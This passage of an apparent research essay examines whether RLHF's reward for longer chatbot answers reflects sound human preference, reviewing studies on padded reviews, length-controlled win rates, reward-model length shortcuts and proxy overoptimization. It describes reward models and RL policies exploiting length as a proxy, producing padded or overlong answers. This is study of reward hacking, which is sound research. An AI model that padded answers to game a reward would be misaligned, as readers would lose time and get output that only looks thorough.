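where $q_A$ and $q_B$ stand for the quality of the two sources of summaries, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the summaries and $c$ is the weight on length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves the difference in quality. After this correction, labelers would still prefer the larger human-feedback model to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than before.

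*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect with a similar method. Human raters preferred the RLHF model's summaries to those of the supervised model it started from 73% of the time. Correcting for length lowered this to 61%, removing about half of the advantage over an even split. The RLHF summaries averaged 161 characters and the supervised ones 132, a difference of perhaps five words. In helpful dialogue, the correction lowered RLHF's win rate only from 64% to 61%.

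The regression doesn't show that raters were mistaken to award RLHF the missing 12 points. Suppose someone posts a question about whether to leave her job, and the longer summary uses its five extra words to mention that she is pregnant. A rater who chooses it for that reason has chosen well, but the regression records only that the longer summary won. It would record the same thing if the five words were filler and the rater fell for it, so the correction would remove sound preferences along with mistaken ones.

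The correction does set a limit on how much of the preference could be mistaken. Even if all 12 points were a mistake, raters would still have preferred the RLHF summaries 61% of the time. This limit depends on the regression, and Lee and colleagues warn that their method assumes the regression has correctly learned how length affects preference. We can conclude little from it about whether raters' preference for longer summaries is sound, because anything from none to all of the effect of length could be.

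### Credit for padding

To test whether people reward length itself, researchers need to add text that carries no information and see whether ratings rise. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, did this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to the conference and wrote a longer version of each without adding anything useful. They turned the review form's headings into introductory sentences, repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, wrote out the form's multiple-choice questions and copied in the paper's abstract. The originals averaged 268 words and the padded versions 755.

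They then randomly assigned each of 458 evaluators one version of one review. All of them had served as reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviews of many papers) at the same conference, and none had seen the original reviews. On average, the padded version scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Because the assignment was random, the padding probably caused the difference. The evaluators also had relevant expertise and access to the paper, so unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to explain the result.

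Evaluators also rated, on a five-point scale, whether each review covered everything it should have. The padded reviews scored 0.83 points higher on this, although they covered nothing that the originals didn't. Scores for constructiveness, support for the reviewer's claims and the reviewer's understanding of the paper rose less, by 0.25 to 0.37 points. In the summary experiments, coverage was also the quality that correlated most closely with overall scores. If experts can mistake repetition for coverage, a rater's report that an answer is more complete doesn't prove that it is.

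This experiment is the best evidence for calling the preference for length an error, because none of the others isolates length as cleanly with human raters. But it applies only loosely to a choice between two short chatbot answers. The padding nearly tripled the length of the reviews, while the premise concerns modest additions to answers that may well be too short. Each evaluator also saw only one version, so they could not notice that a shorter one contained the same points. Raters in RLHF usually can, although they might miss the repetition in a quick comparison.

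Outside the experiment, trusting length may serve evaluators well, as it did the mortgage rater at shorter lengths. Goldberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which accepted journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations, which suggests that longer reviews are sometimes better. But if padding raises the score, RLHF can train a model to produce padded answers in bulk. Trusting length may then become unreliable, even if it worked on the original dataset and the rater has not changed.

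### Longer answers that were no safer

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, the clinical study that reported a "verbosity bias", the data on individual choices suggest that the preference for length did less harm than it first appeared. Clinicians chose between two anonymous answers and also scored each one on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. Among 5,162 comparisons with harmlessness scores, the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one in only 4.0%, the same in 42.0% and higher in 54.0%. For accuracy, the chosen answer scored lower in just 2.1%.

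When the two answers differed in harmlessness, clinicians chose the one they rated safer about 93% of the time. The same clinician gave both the vote and the scores, and may have scored an answer higher because she already liked it. Even so, a preference for length probably didn't often lead clinicians to pick an answer they themselves thought more dangerous. They could still have missed dangers in both answers, which the scores can't show.

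The conflict between preference and safety is clearer in the rankings of models. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the model in second place. But the models didn't all face the same cases, so part of that gap may be due to harder questions. Harder cases may also partly explain why longer answers failed on harmlessness about twice as often as shorter ones. Failures were more common when the case description was long, and a complicated case plausibly calls for a long answer.

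The paper also reports that "surface" features predicted the clinicians' votes slightly better than safety scores did. These features included length, but also the clinicians' own ratings of how clear and complete an answer was. Completeness is one of the best reasons to prefer a longer answer, and a doctor reading advice about a patient has good reason to care about clarity. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of length alone.

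### The share that is sound

None of these studies measures how much of the preference for a little more length is sound. That would require comparing an original answer with two longer versions of equal length, one with useful additions and one with padding. If raters scored the useful version eight points above the original and the padded version two points above it, about a quarter of the apparent reward for length would be credit for appearance. Goldberg and colleagues had only the original and padded versions, while Stiennon and colleagues' editors produced only the original and improved ones. In PRISM, the answers differed in length, content and style at once.

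For answers of roughly 50 to 100 words, most of the preference is probably sound. At that length, an ordinary writer who adds a sentence usually adds a fact, an example or a condition, and the participants in PRISM asked for these. The summary editors had the same instinct, and their colleagues endorsed the results. Some raters will also have rewarded answers for looking fuller, but the padding experiment began with texts nearly five times as long as the median PRISM answer, so its effect may not carry over to answers this short.

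The sound share of the length preference probably shrinks as answers get longer, because useful additions run out while evaluators may still give credit for looking thorough. The evaluators at NeurIPS still gave this credit to reviews of 755 words, although nothing after about the first 268 words was new. It is therefore much safer to assume that the preference is genuine for the short answers in PRISM than for comparisons between answers of several hundred words, which developers collect once an earlier round of training has made the model's answers longer.

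## Does the human preference turn down when answers get very long?

The second premise holds only if, past some length, raters like an answer less as it gets longer. It isn't enough for them to stop caring about extra length.

Raters could compare two versions of an answer, one 100 words longer than the other, and repeat this from ever longer starting points. Their preference for the longer version *weakens* if its share of choices falls from, for example, 70% to 60%. It *flattens* if the share settles at 50%, where raters no longer mind which version they get, and *reverses* if the share drops below 50%. By the comparison test, raters stop endorsing the longer version only when the preference reverses. Stiennon and colleagues' news-summary scores are consistent with a weakening preference, since extra length still went with higher scores for every source.

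Researchers rarely compare neighbouring lengths like this. More often they sort the pairs in a dataset by difference in length and count how often the longer answer wins. The table gives that count for the single-peaked rater, who likes 400 words best, and the saturating rater, who always prefers longer answers. The shorter answer always has 200 words.

| Length of the longer answer | Single-peaked rater picks it | Saturating rater picks it |
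|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 68% | 68% |
| 400 words | 73% | 77% |
| 500 words | 68% | 81% |
| 600 words | 50% | 84% |
| 700 words | 22% | 85% |

The single-peaked rater chooses the longer answer over the 200-word one less often once it passes 400 words, but still chooses it more than half the time until it reaches 600. The saturating rater's share never falls. A falling share therefore suggests that the rater has a preferred length, even while the share is above one half, because it implies that she would choose 400 words over 500 if she saw them together. This inference holds only if the shorter answer stays the same and the writing stays equally good, and real data usually meets neither condition.

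### Win rates by difference in length

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) report a curve of this kind in *PARIKSHA*. They compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages, using questions about health, money and local culture, such as how a debit card differs from a credit card. The raters worked for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits mainly in rural and marginalised communities. They read two answers on a smartphone, picked one or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three people judged each of 21,690 pairs, and the majority decided the result. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

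The human raters slightly favoured longer answers, and more so as the difference in length grew. GPT-4 had a slightly weaker preference, with the longer answer winning about 60% of the time when the difference was between 40 and 100 words. Beyond 100 words, the longer answer's advantage shrank. Watts and colleagues call this a decrease in the bias, and they don't describe the longer answer as winning less than half the time with either the human raters or GPT-4.

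A decline is still more interesting than a plateau, since the saturating rater in the table would never produce a decline. But Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words, so in any pair that differed by more than 100 words, the shorter answer had fewer than 200. The mortgage rater would still want a longer answer at 300 words. If the decline reflects a best length, that length is surprisingly short for questions such as how to improve your posture.

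Watts and colleagues also suggest that the decline may reflect gibberish in the longest answers, since the models were weak in these languages. A rater who rejects a 300-word answer because the second half is nonsense hasn't shown that 300 good words would be too many. In a separate task, raters judged all 2,880 answers one at a time and ticked a box if an answer was gibberish, so anyone with the data could remove those answers and see whether the decline remains. Differences between models would still be a problem, because a model that habitually writes up to the limit appears mostly in pairs with large length differences, where its other faults could lower the preference for the longer answer.

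Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, plotted human choices in a similar way. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, and measured the difference in length as a percentage. People tended to choose the longer answer. However, a percentage doesn't show how long the answers were. A 40-word answer is twice as long as a 20-word one, and an 800-word answer is twice as long as a 400-word one, but we would expect people to prefer the shorter answer only in the second pair. If most pairs in a dataset are short, the longer answer could win at every percentage even if raters usually reject 800-word answers.

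Saito and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge pairs from the dataset. It often agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one, because it still tended to pick the longer one. On their measure of this imbalance, where zero means equal agreement in both cases, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 0.428. In a separate test, GPT-4 compared answers that a single model had written to three prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Once the difference in length was large enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer.

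These results don't show a reversal in people either, because the shorter answers people chose may have been better for reasons unrelated to length. But they do show that GPT-4 is a poor substitute for human raters here. Its preference could keep rising at lengths where human preference had turned down, and a researcher relying on GPT-4 would conclude that there was no best length. The researcher also can't correct for this by assuming that GPT-4 always prefers longer answers more strongly than people do, since the raters in India had a slightly stronger preference for them than GPT-4 did.

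### Votes on longer answers

A reversal should be easier to find on Arena, where answers are much longer. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that answers there averaged 563 tokens in mid-2024 and 995 a year later. Caoui fitted an economic model of consumer demand to about 85,000 votes on English conversations. The model gives each user a separate taste for length and lets the average taste depend on the prompt. The estimated average favored longer answers for every topic, including mathematics and coding.

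This finding can't rule out a reversal, because the model fits the effect of length as a straight line. Going from 500 to 1,000 tokens adds as much value as going from 3,000 to 3,500, so the estimated effect can't rise at first and fall later. The positive slope shows that longer answers did better on average, but preference could still decline among the longest. Caoui also warns that longer answers tend to be more complete and accurate, so the slope partly reflects those qualities.

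Users differed widely, however. In the fullest version of the model, an increase of one standard deviation in length (about 1,200 tokens across all the Arena answers) added 0.68 to an answer's value for the average user, and this effect had a standard deviation of 1.05 across users. If the effect follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, about a quarter of users would prefer the shorter answer to a typical prompt, other things being equal. The comparable estimate from PRISM, where answers were much shorter, was about 9%. The difference could arise because longer answers exceed more people's preferred length. But it could also arise because Arena attracts researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may have less patience for long answers than PRISM's crowdworkers, or because the two estimates come from different statistical models.

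Some of this apparent disagreement between users could also come from fitting straight lines to a shared preference that levels off as answers get longer. Suppose everyone prefers 600 tokens to 300, but nobody cares whether an answer has 1,500 or 3,000. A straight line steep enough to fit the first preference predicts that 3,000 tokens will nearly always beat 1,500, yet the votes would split evenly. A model that uses only straight lines can fit both facts by treating some users as liking length and others as disliking it. The simplest version of Caoui's model, which gives all users the same taste, estimates a weight on length of only 0.09. The dataset contains about 1.5 conversations per user or session, so there is little chance to check whether the same person consistently likes or dislikes length.

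Adding a squared term for length, or grouping answers by length, would help separate these possibilities. The most useful groups would contain pairs in which both answers are long. If 2,000-token answers usually lost to 1,000-token answers from the same model, Arena's votes would come close to showing that the preference for longer answers reverses.

### When raters call an answer verbose

Researchers can also ask people directly whether an answer is too long, though some raters complain without being asked. In PRISM, 7% of participants requested shorter answers at least once. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets include systematic ratings of length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the guidelines for raters, which include a five-point scale from succinct to verbose.

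The scale measures length relative to what the prompt asks for, which a word count does not. If someone asks a yes-or-no question, a plain "yes" is succinct. An answer that says "yes", restates the question and explains the reason is verbose, even if it is only 30 words long. A score of 3 means the answer is neither especially long nor especially short for the prompt.

But the guidelines allow an answer to score 5 for verbosity either because it repeats itself or because it is full of useful detail, so a high score doesn't mean the answer is too long. An answer that scores 4 could still get longer before it became "fully detailed or rambling". The "just about right" scale used in food research would instead record whether the rater wanted a shorter answer.

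Raters also scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, so comparing average helpfulness across verbosity scores could reveal a best length. If the average rose up to a verbosity score of 3 and fell at 4 and 5, people would seem to prefer answers of medium length for the prompt. A single correlation between the two scores could miss this pattern, as it can for the mortgage rater. The correlation could also be positive if helpfulness peaked at 4 and fell only slightly at 5.

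Even a clear peak would be hard to interpret, though, because the guidelines describe a perfectly helpful answer as one that is "to the point without any unnecessary information". Raters who follow this instruction will mark down a padded answer whether or not the padding bothers them. Wang and colleagues also told raters that, when choosing between two answers, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on their choice. Raters were to penalise irrelevant detail as a lack of clarity and missing information as a lack of completeness, and to slightly prefer the shorter answer if the two were otherwise tied. A rater who chooses the shorter of two long answers may therefore be following the instructions rather than showing a personal preference.

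The raters' written reasons may be more revealing. Wang and colleagues found words about length, such as "concise" or "thorough", in 31.2% of them, and words about correctness in 49.4%. Raters evidently notice length even when instructed not to give it much weight, but the 31.2% combines praise for brevity with praise for detail. Plotting the two separately against answer length would be better evidence on the second premise. If the preference turns down, praise for brevity should overtake praise for detail at some length. The answers in this dataset average 1,695 characters, several times the length of a typical PRISM answer, so they might be long enough to show this.

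### The cost of reading and listening

The preference could turn down because long answers take more effort to use, even if every sentence is informative. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether length affects how well people spot a chatbot's mistakes. They gave 24 people, most of whom did analytical work in their jobs, 15 critical-thinking problems with explanations of 42 to 150 words by GPT-5. In seven of the explanations, the researchers kept the reasoning but made the final conclusion wrong. Participants judged whether each explanation was correct, and the researchers sorted the explanations into short, medium and long thirds.

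| Explanation | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion: people judged it correctly | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Right conclusion: people judged it correctly | 72% | 81% | 80% |

These estimates rise and then fall, as the second premise requires, but they measure accuracy rather than preference. A reader may well prefer an explanation that makes an error harder to notice. Friedman and colleagues cite a note-taking experiment by Xinyue Chen and others, in which people preferred more help from an AI system but did better on a test after a moderate amount. If length works the same way, raters will keep choosing longer answers after those answers stop serving them well. That would support the looser version of the middle position.

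The evidence for an advantage of medium length is also weak. The seven wrong explanations were divided among three length groups, just over two per group on average, so one unusually obvious error could account for much of the advantage. The 95% confidence interval for medium explanations (36% to 71%) overlaps the interval for long ones (17% to 49%). The length groups also covered different problems, and "long" meant at most 150 words, well below the length at which most readers would probably tire.

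In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) varied the effort of taking in an answer while keeping its words the same. They took 100 pairs of answers from PRISM, a quarter of them from the 10% with the largest differences in length, and used a speech program to read them aloud. The 94 participants either read or listened to the answers and rated them from 1 to 100. Listeners had to play each answer to the end before they could skip or replay anything.

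Longer answers received higher ratings in both formats, with a length coefficient of 4.92 rating points for text and 3.52 for audio. Broukhim and colleagues compared the formats in a single model and estimated a difference of 1.53 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 3.02), which is barely statistically significant.

The time it takes to listen could explain this gap. Audio trials took 136 seconds on average and text trials 79, so each extra sentence probably took longer to hear than to read. In the earlier example, where each word takes the same effort to read, doubling that effort would lower the rater's best length from about 500 words to about 370 and weaken the preference for longer answers at every length below that.

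Broukhim and colleagues favour a different explanation, that listeners can't skim an answer or see how long it is, so they can't use its length as a quick sign of quality. If they are right, the coefficient for text is higher partly because readers reward answers for looking thorough, as in the experiment with padded reviews. Participants also found the two formats about equally difficult, which suggests that the extra time didn't feel like extra work, although an answer can be tedious without being difficult. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because audio both takes longer and hides the length. Showing readers one sentence at a time would hide the length without forcing them to go slowly.

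In a smaller follow-up, 45 people heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. Length then had almost no effect on their ratings, which suggests that the preference for longer answers depends on how people receive them. But the follow-up used only 30 prompts and, like the main experiment, mostly short answers written by 2023 chatbots.

### An experiment that could find a reversal

There is very little direct evidence that the preference reverses. None of these studies shows people choosing the shorter of two answers because the other was too long. Evaluators even rated the padded conference reviews higher than the originals, though no evaluator saw both versions.

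It would still be strange if the preference never turned down, since nobody wants 5,000 words on the capital of Australia. It is less clear at what length the turn comes. If it comes at 300 words for ordinary questions, a chatbot could easily exceed that. If it comes at 3,000, most answers will never be that long, and the second premise could be true but make little practical difference.

To find the length at which preference turns down, researchers need answers to the same questions at several controlled lengths. For each question, an expert could list the relevant facts from most to least useful. A writer would then prepare two sets of answers at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 words. In the *information set*, each longer answer would add the next facts on the list. In the *padding set*, every answer would contain only the facts in the 100-word version, and the extra words would restate,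 introduce or summarize them. The writer would keep the tone and formatting the same throughout, because raters can prefer an answer for its headings and bullet points alone.

Raters would choose questions they want answered from a list, then compare answers of neighbouring lengths, such as 400 and 800 words. The questions should include simple facts, instructions, explanations, personal advice and decisions such as choosing a mortgage. Some raters would also have to use an answer before judging it, for example to work out which of two bank offers is cheaper. They would then say whether the answer was too short, too long or about right. These judgments would serve as the reflection test, and the side-by-side choices as the comparison test.

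The number of raters needed depends on how sharp the reversal is. The mortgage rater picks 600 words over 400 only 27% of the time, and about 35 independent choices would usually be enough to distinguish that from an even split. If the longer answer won 45% of the time, researchers would need about 780. Collecting 780 choices for every combination of five types of question, four pairs of neighbouring lengths and two sets of answers would take roughly 31,000 choices, about half as many as the pairwise judgements Watts and colleagues collected.

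If raters began to prefer the shorter answer in both sets, the strict version of the second premise would be true for that type of question, and the length at which their preference changed would indicate the best length. If this happened only in the padding set, raters would be objecting to empty text, and a model that kept adding useful facts might never write too much for them. If raters still chose 1,600 padded words over 800, that would be strong evidence against the strict version. The looser version could still be true only if people who had used the longer answers said they were too long.

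## How a reward model loses the point at which raters would stop

The third premise is that, if raters do have a best length, the reward model's score keeps rising beyond it. This could happen because raters never compared answers that were long enough, because the reward model uses length as a proxy for quality, or because the raters' choices don't reflect a drawback that matters to readers later.

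### Answers that nobody compared

The mortgage rater likes 400 words best, but suppose she compared only answers of 100 to 300 words. Her values at those two lengths are -2.25 and -0.25, so a straight line through them rises by 1 for every 100 words:

$$r(L) = \frac{L}{100} - 3.25$$

The line summarises her choices fairly well. At 200 words it gives -1.25, close to her true value of -1. But at 800 words it gives a very high score, 4.75, to an answer she would strongly dislike and value at -4.

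It isn't quite right even between 100 and 300 words, because her preference weakens as answers get longer. About 650 choices, half between answers of 100 and 200 words and half between answers of 200 and 300, would usually be enough to detect this weakening. But the weakening alone doesn't reveal whether her preference ever reverses, as the saturating rater showed.

| Score | 200 words beats 100 | 300 words beats 200 | 800 words beats 300 |
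|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 73% | 73% | 99% |
| Saturating curve | 78% | 68% | 74% |
| Single-peaked curve | 78% | 68% | 2% |

Adding a few long answers to the data doesn't solve the problem if the score must be linear in length. Suppose that 5 in every 100 pairs compare an 800-word answer with a 400-word one, and that the rater nearly always picks the shorter. The best-fitting line then rises by about 0.3 per 100 words instead of 1. It understates how much she wants a longer answer at 200 words, and it still predicts that she will pick 800 words over 400 about 76% of the time. A more flexible score could fit both kinds of pair.

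Real reward models are flexible, but that makes their scores for unfamiliar answers hard to predict. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Models of the same size differed only in the random seeds for their initial training and fine-tuning, and they were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same source. But the raters' choices did not fully determine how the models scored new summaries. When two models with different initial training each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

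Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging five reward models with different initial training improved summaries overall but didn't control their length. After reinforcement learning against the average score, summaries were twice as long as before, and training against each model separately also lengthened them substantially. In the human choices, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and both were much shorter than the summaries written after training. Averaging would cancel many of the models' errors if those errors were independent, but the researchers suggest that all the models extended the same pattern in the same wrong direction. If so, agreement between reward models is poor evidence that they are right about very long answers.

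Eisenstein and colleagues call the new summaries too verbose, but they relied on automatic judges and didn't ask people to compare the summaries with shorter ones. Readers may well accept a Reddit summary that is twice as long. The experiment therefore shows that the score keeps rising well beyond the lengths in the data, but not that the summaries passed the length at which people would stop preferring longer ones.

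It also suggests that the reward causes the lengthening, since reinforcement learning doesn't always make text longer. When the researchers instead rewarded summaries for agreeing with the source document, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

### Length as a shortcut

Even when the data include long answers, a reward model can fail to learn the length beyond which raters prefer shorter answers if a simpler rule predicts almost as many of their choices. Suppose that in 90% of pairs both answers are shorter than the best length, and raters pick the longer one 70% of the time. In the other 10%, both are longer than the best length, and raters pick the shorter one 70% of the time. Always predicting the longer answer would be right in 66% of all pairs. A reward model that found the best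 length for every question would be right in 70%. It would gain only four percentage points by learning how the best length depends on the question, such as that one sentence is enough for a question about the capital of Australia but not for one about a mortgage.

Singhal and colleagues studied how strongly reward models rely on length in three settings. Only WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, used human raters, who compared answers to general questions. The Stack dataset paired answers to technical questions and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. For RLCD, a set of assistant dialogues, a language model wrote both answers, and its instructions, such as a request to be unhelpful, determined which one counted as preferred.

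| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of answers in the data (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model picks the preferred answer | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
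| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT's raters picked the longer answer only slightly more often than chance. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of 0.72. The longer answers may have been better, so this correlation doesn't prove that the reward model was wrong, but the human choices it was trained on depended much less on length than its scores did.

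Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training to find out how this happens. After each pass through the data, they recorded the difference between the preferred answer's score and the rejected one's. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. When the model scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not the rater had preferred it. A small number of easy pairs in which the rater preferred the longer answer may therefore have had a large influence on what the model learned.

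This pattern is a reason to doubt that a reward model will learn the length beyond which raters stop preferring longer answers. Raters who reject an answer for being too long pick the shorter one, and the comparisons in which raters picked the shorter answer are the ones that the model confidently got wrong. Many raters will have picked the shorter answer for other reasons, though, so the errors don't show that any rater found WebGPT's answers too long.

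The researchers also removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between score and length almost vanished, and the reward model still picked the preferred answer 61.9% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation also vanished, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62, so a score can become tied to length even when longer answers don't win more often. Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar with lists, which appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected chatbot answers but in roughly half of the answers after reinforcement learning.

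Singhal and colleagues then measured how much of the increase in reward during PPO came from length. They grouped answers into 20-token length bands and calculated how much the reward rose within each band. These within-band increases accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which left more overlap, the share was 15%, so most of the gain still came from longer answers.

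Their best-known experiment replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{T} - 1\right|$$

The researchers set the target length $T$ to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated raters, run on OpenAI's models, rated the resulting chatbots about as highly as those trained with the learned reward. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did worse on WebGPT and RLCD, winning only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Rewarding length during training must therefore have changed more than the length of the answers. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target.

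The length-only reward peaks at a target length, which weakens the common reading of this result as evidence that RLHF rewards length for its own sake. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, while one of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. The researchers supplied this turning point themselves, picking the targets by hand so that answers would grow without becoming too long. Their WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the 230 produced with the learned reward, and won 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the learned reward. The additional 112 tokens seem to have gained very little. This fits well with the view that raters soundly prefer somewhat longer answers but strong optimization pushes length past the point where they would stop. However, the raters were simulated, and people might have chosen differently.

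### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to make their reward models less sensitive to length, so the results from 2023 may no longer be typical. A better test of the third premise is to show people and reward models the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 short questions from Arena. A language model rewrote an answer to make it wordier, then rewrote that version to remove the wordiness, so both answers in a pair were the model's rewrites. For each pair, a majority vote of three people determined the human preference. Reward models and chatbots acting as judges preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

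The researchers repeated the test for list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user and vagueness. Averaged over these four features and wordiness, having more of a feature correlated at -0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. On average, the reward model favored changes that people slightly disliked, even though its training data included human choices. The average doesn't show how much people disliked wordiness in particular.

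*One Bias After Another*, from March 2026, includes a test of five open reward models on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, an incorrect one and a longer version of the correct one, averaging 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. The longer version explained each step in more detail and added context. The paper reports how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

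| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | -7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | -11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | -13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | -25.0 |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually scored the correct one higher when that one was much longer. With the four newer reward models, by contrast, lengthening a correct solution lowered its score often enough that incorrect solutions won more of the comparisons. For these newer models and this kind of problem, the score does not keep rising with length, so the third premise looks false.

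The newer models may still have missed the raters' turning point, since a score can start to fall too early as well as never fall. Many people would find 477 words too long for a school mathematics problem, but few who checked the solutions would choose a wrong one because it was shorter. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong solution at least as high as the correct one 44% of the time. According to *One Bias After Another*, developers trained the newer models on data selected to remove the preference for wordy answers, and may have overcorrected.

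Length also seems to affect these models' scores less on other questions. The researchers had the five models score 64 answers to each of a set of general instructions, and the correlation between length and score for the same prompt had an average absolute value of 0.10. Singhal and colleagues reported 0.55 to 0.72 for a similar measure, although with different models and questions. But a correlation near zero can occur even if the score peaks at some length, as the mortgage example showed. It can also occur because length has no effect on the score, in which case the score has no turning point to pass on.

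### A cost that the ratings leave out

A reward model could predict every choice correctly and still miss the length that serves readers best, if the choices don't reflect something readers value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this kind of omission mathematically. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited. A machine maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

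They first show that if the process settles, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The lowest possible value may be tolerable, so this isn't always a disaster.

The main theorem says when it must become one. Write $U(s)$ for the person's value of a state $s$, and $C(s) \le 0$ for the limit on resources. Suppose that for every level of value $u$, the set

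$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Then full optimization of any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's value down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, since without it some incomplete proxy would avoid this outcome.

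Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a simpler set of sufficient conditions. The main one is diminishing returns. For each attribute, the value gained per unit of resources,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

must never increase as the attribute grows, and must approach zero. The attributes must also contribute separately to both value and resource use, and the resource cost of adding to any attribute must stay above some positive minimum. Their example is a website that values advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the well-being of its community, but has only so much of its users' attention. When it optimizes for any two of these, total value at first rises and later falls.

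For chatbot answers, the ignored attribute could be the reader's time. This is only an illustration, because a reward model is a fitted network, not a formula with a list of attributes. In the earlier example, the information in an answer is worth $s(L)$, and the time spent reading subtracts 0.2 for every 100 words. The reader does best at about 500 words. Going from 500 to 1,000 words adds 0.37 in information but subtracts 1 for time, and a 2,000-word answer leaves her worse off than a 100-word one. A proxy that counted only information would still score the longest answer highest.

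The theorem assumes that optimization continues to the end. That assumption matters here because going from 1,000 to 2,000 words raises the proxy by only 0.03, so even a weak penalty on KL distance could stop answers from growing that far. Diminishing returns make extra length worse for the reader, but they also reduce how much it raises the proxy. An omitted cost may therefore make answers somewhat too long but not endless. Readers can also stop reading, which limits how much time they lose.

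Reading time also differs from the theorem's ignored attributes because it follows largely from an answer's length, which is available to the reward model, whereas the model has no information about the well-being of a community. The burden of reading is lost before the reward model is trained, when a rater skims two answers and never has to use either. If raters felt that burden, their choices would reflect it and the reward model could learn it. This mechanism therefore belongs to the looser version of the middle position.

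### Whether better data would restore the turn

An obvious objection to the third premise is that developers could collect comparisons on both sides of the best length, since a large network can represent a curve with a peak. There is some evidence that reward models trained on ordinary human choices can produce scores that level off as answers get longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a flexible curve to the relationship between length and score, as a first step towards removing that relationship. The reward models were trained on HH-RLHF, in which people chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. Scores rose almost in a straight line for short answers, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly.

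However, the dip may not mark the length at which raters would stop. The curve averages over questions with different best lengths, and scores could fall for very long answers because the longest answers in the data were rambling or off topic. The same dip in human choices between equally good answers would be much stronger evidence.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the version with more wordiness, jargon or another of their five features lost, and then trained the reward models further. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. New examples can therefore change what a reward model learns, but most of the disagreement remained. Examples in which the longer answer always loses also teach a model to penalize length in general rather than to favor the best length for each question, and the results on school mathematics suggest what that can lead to.

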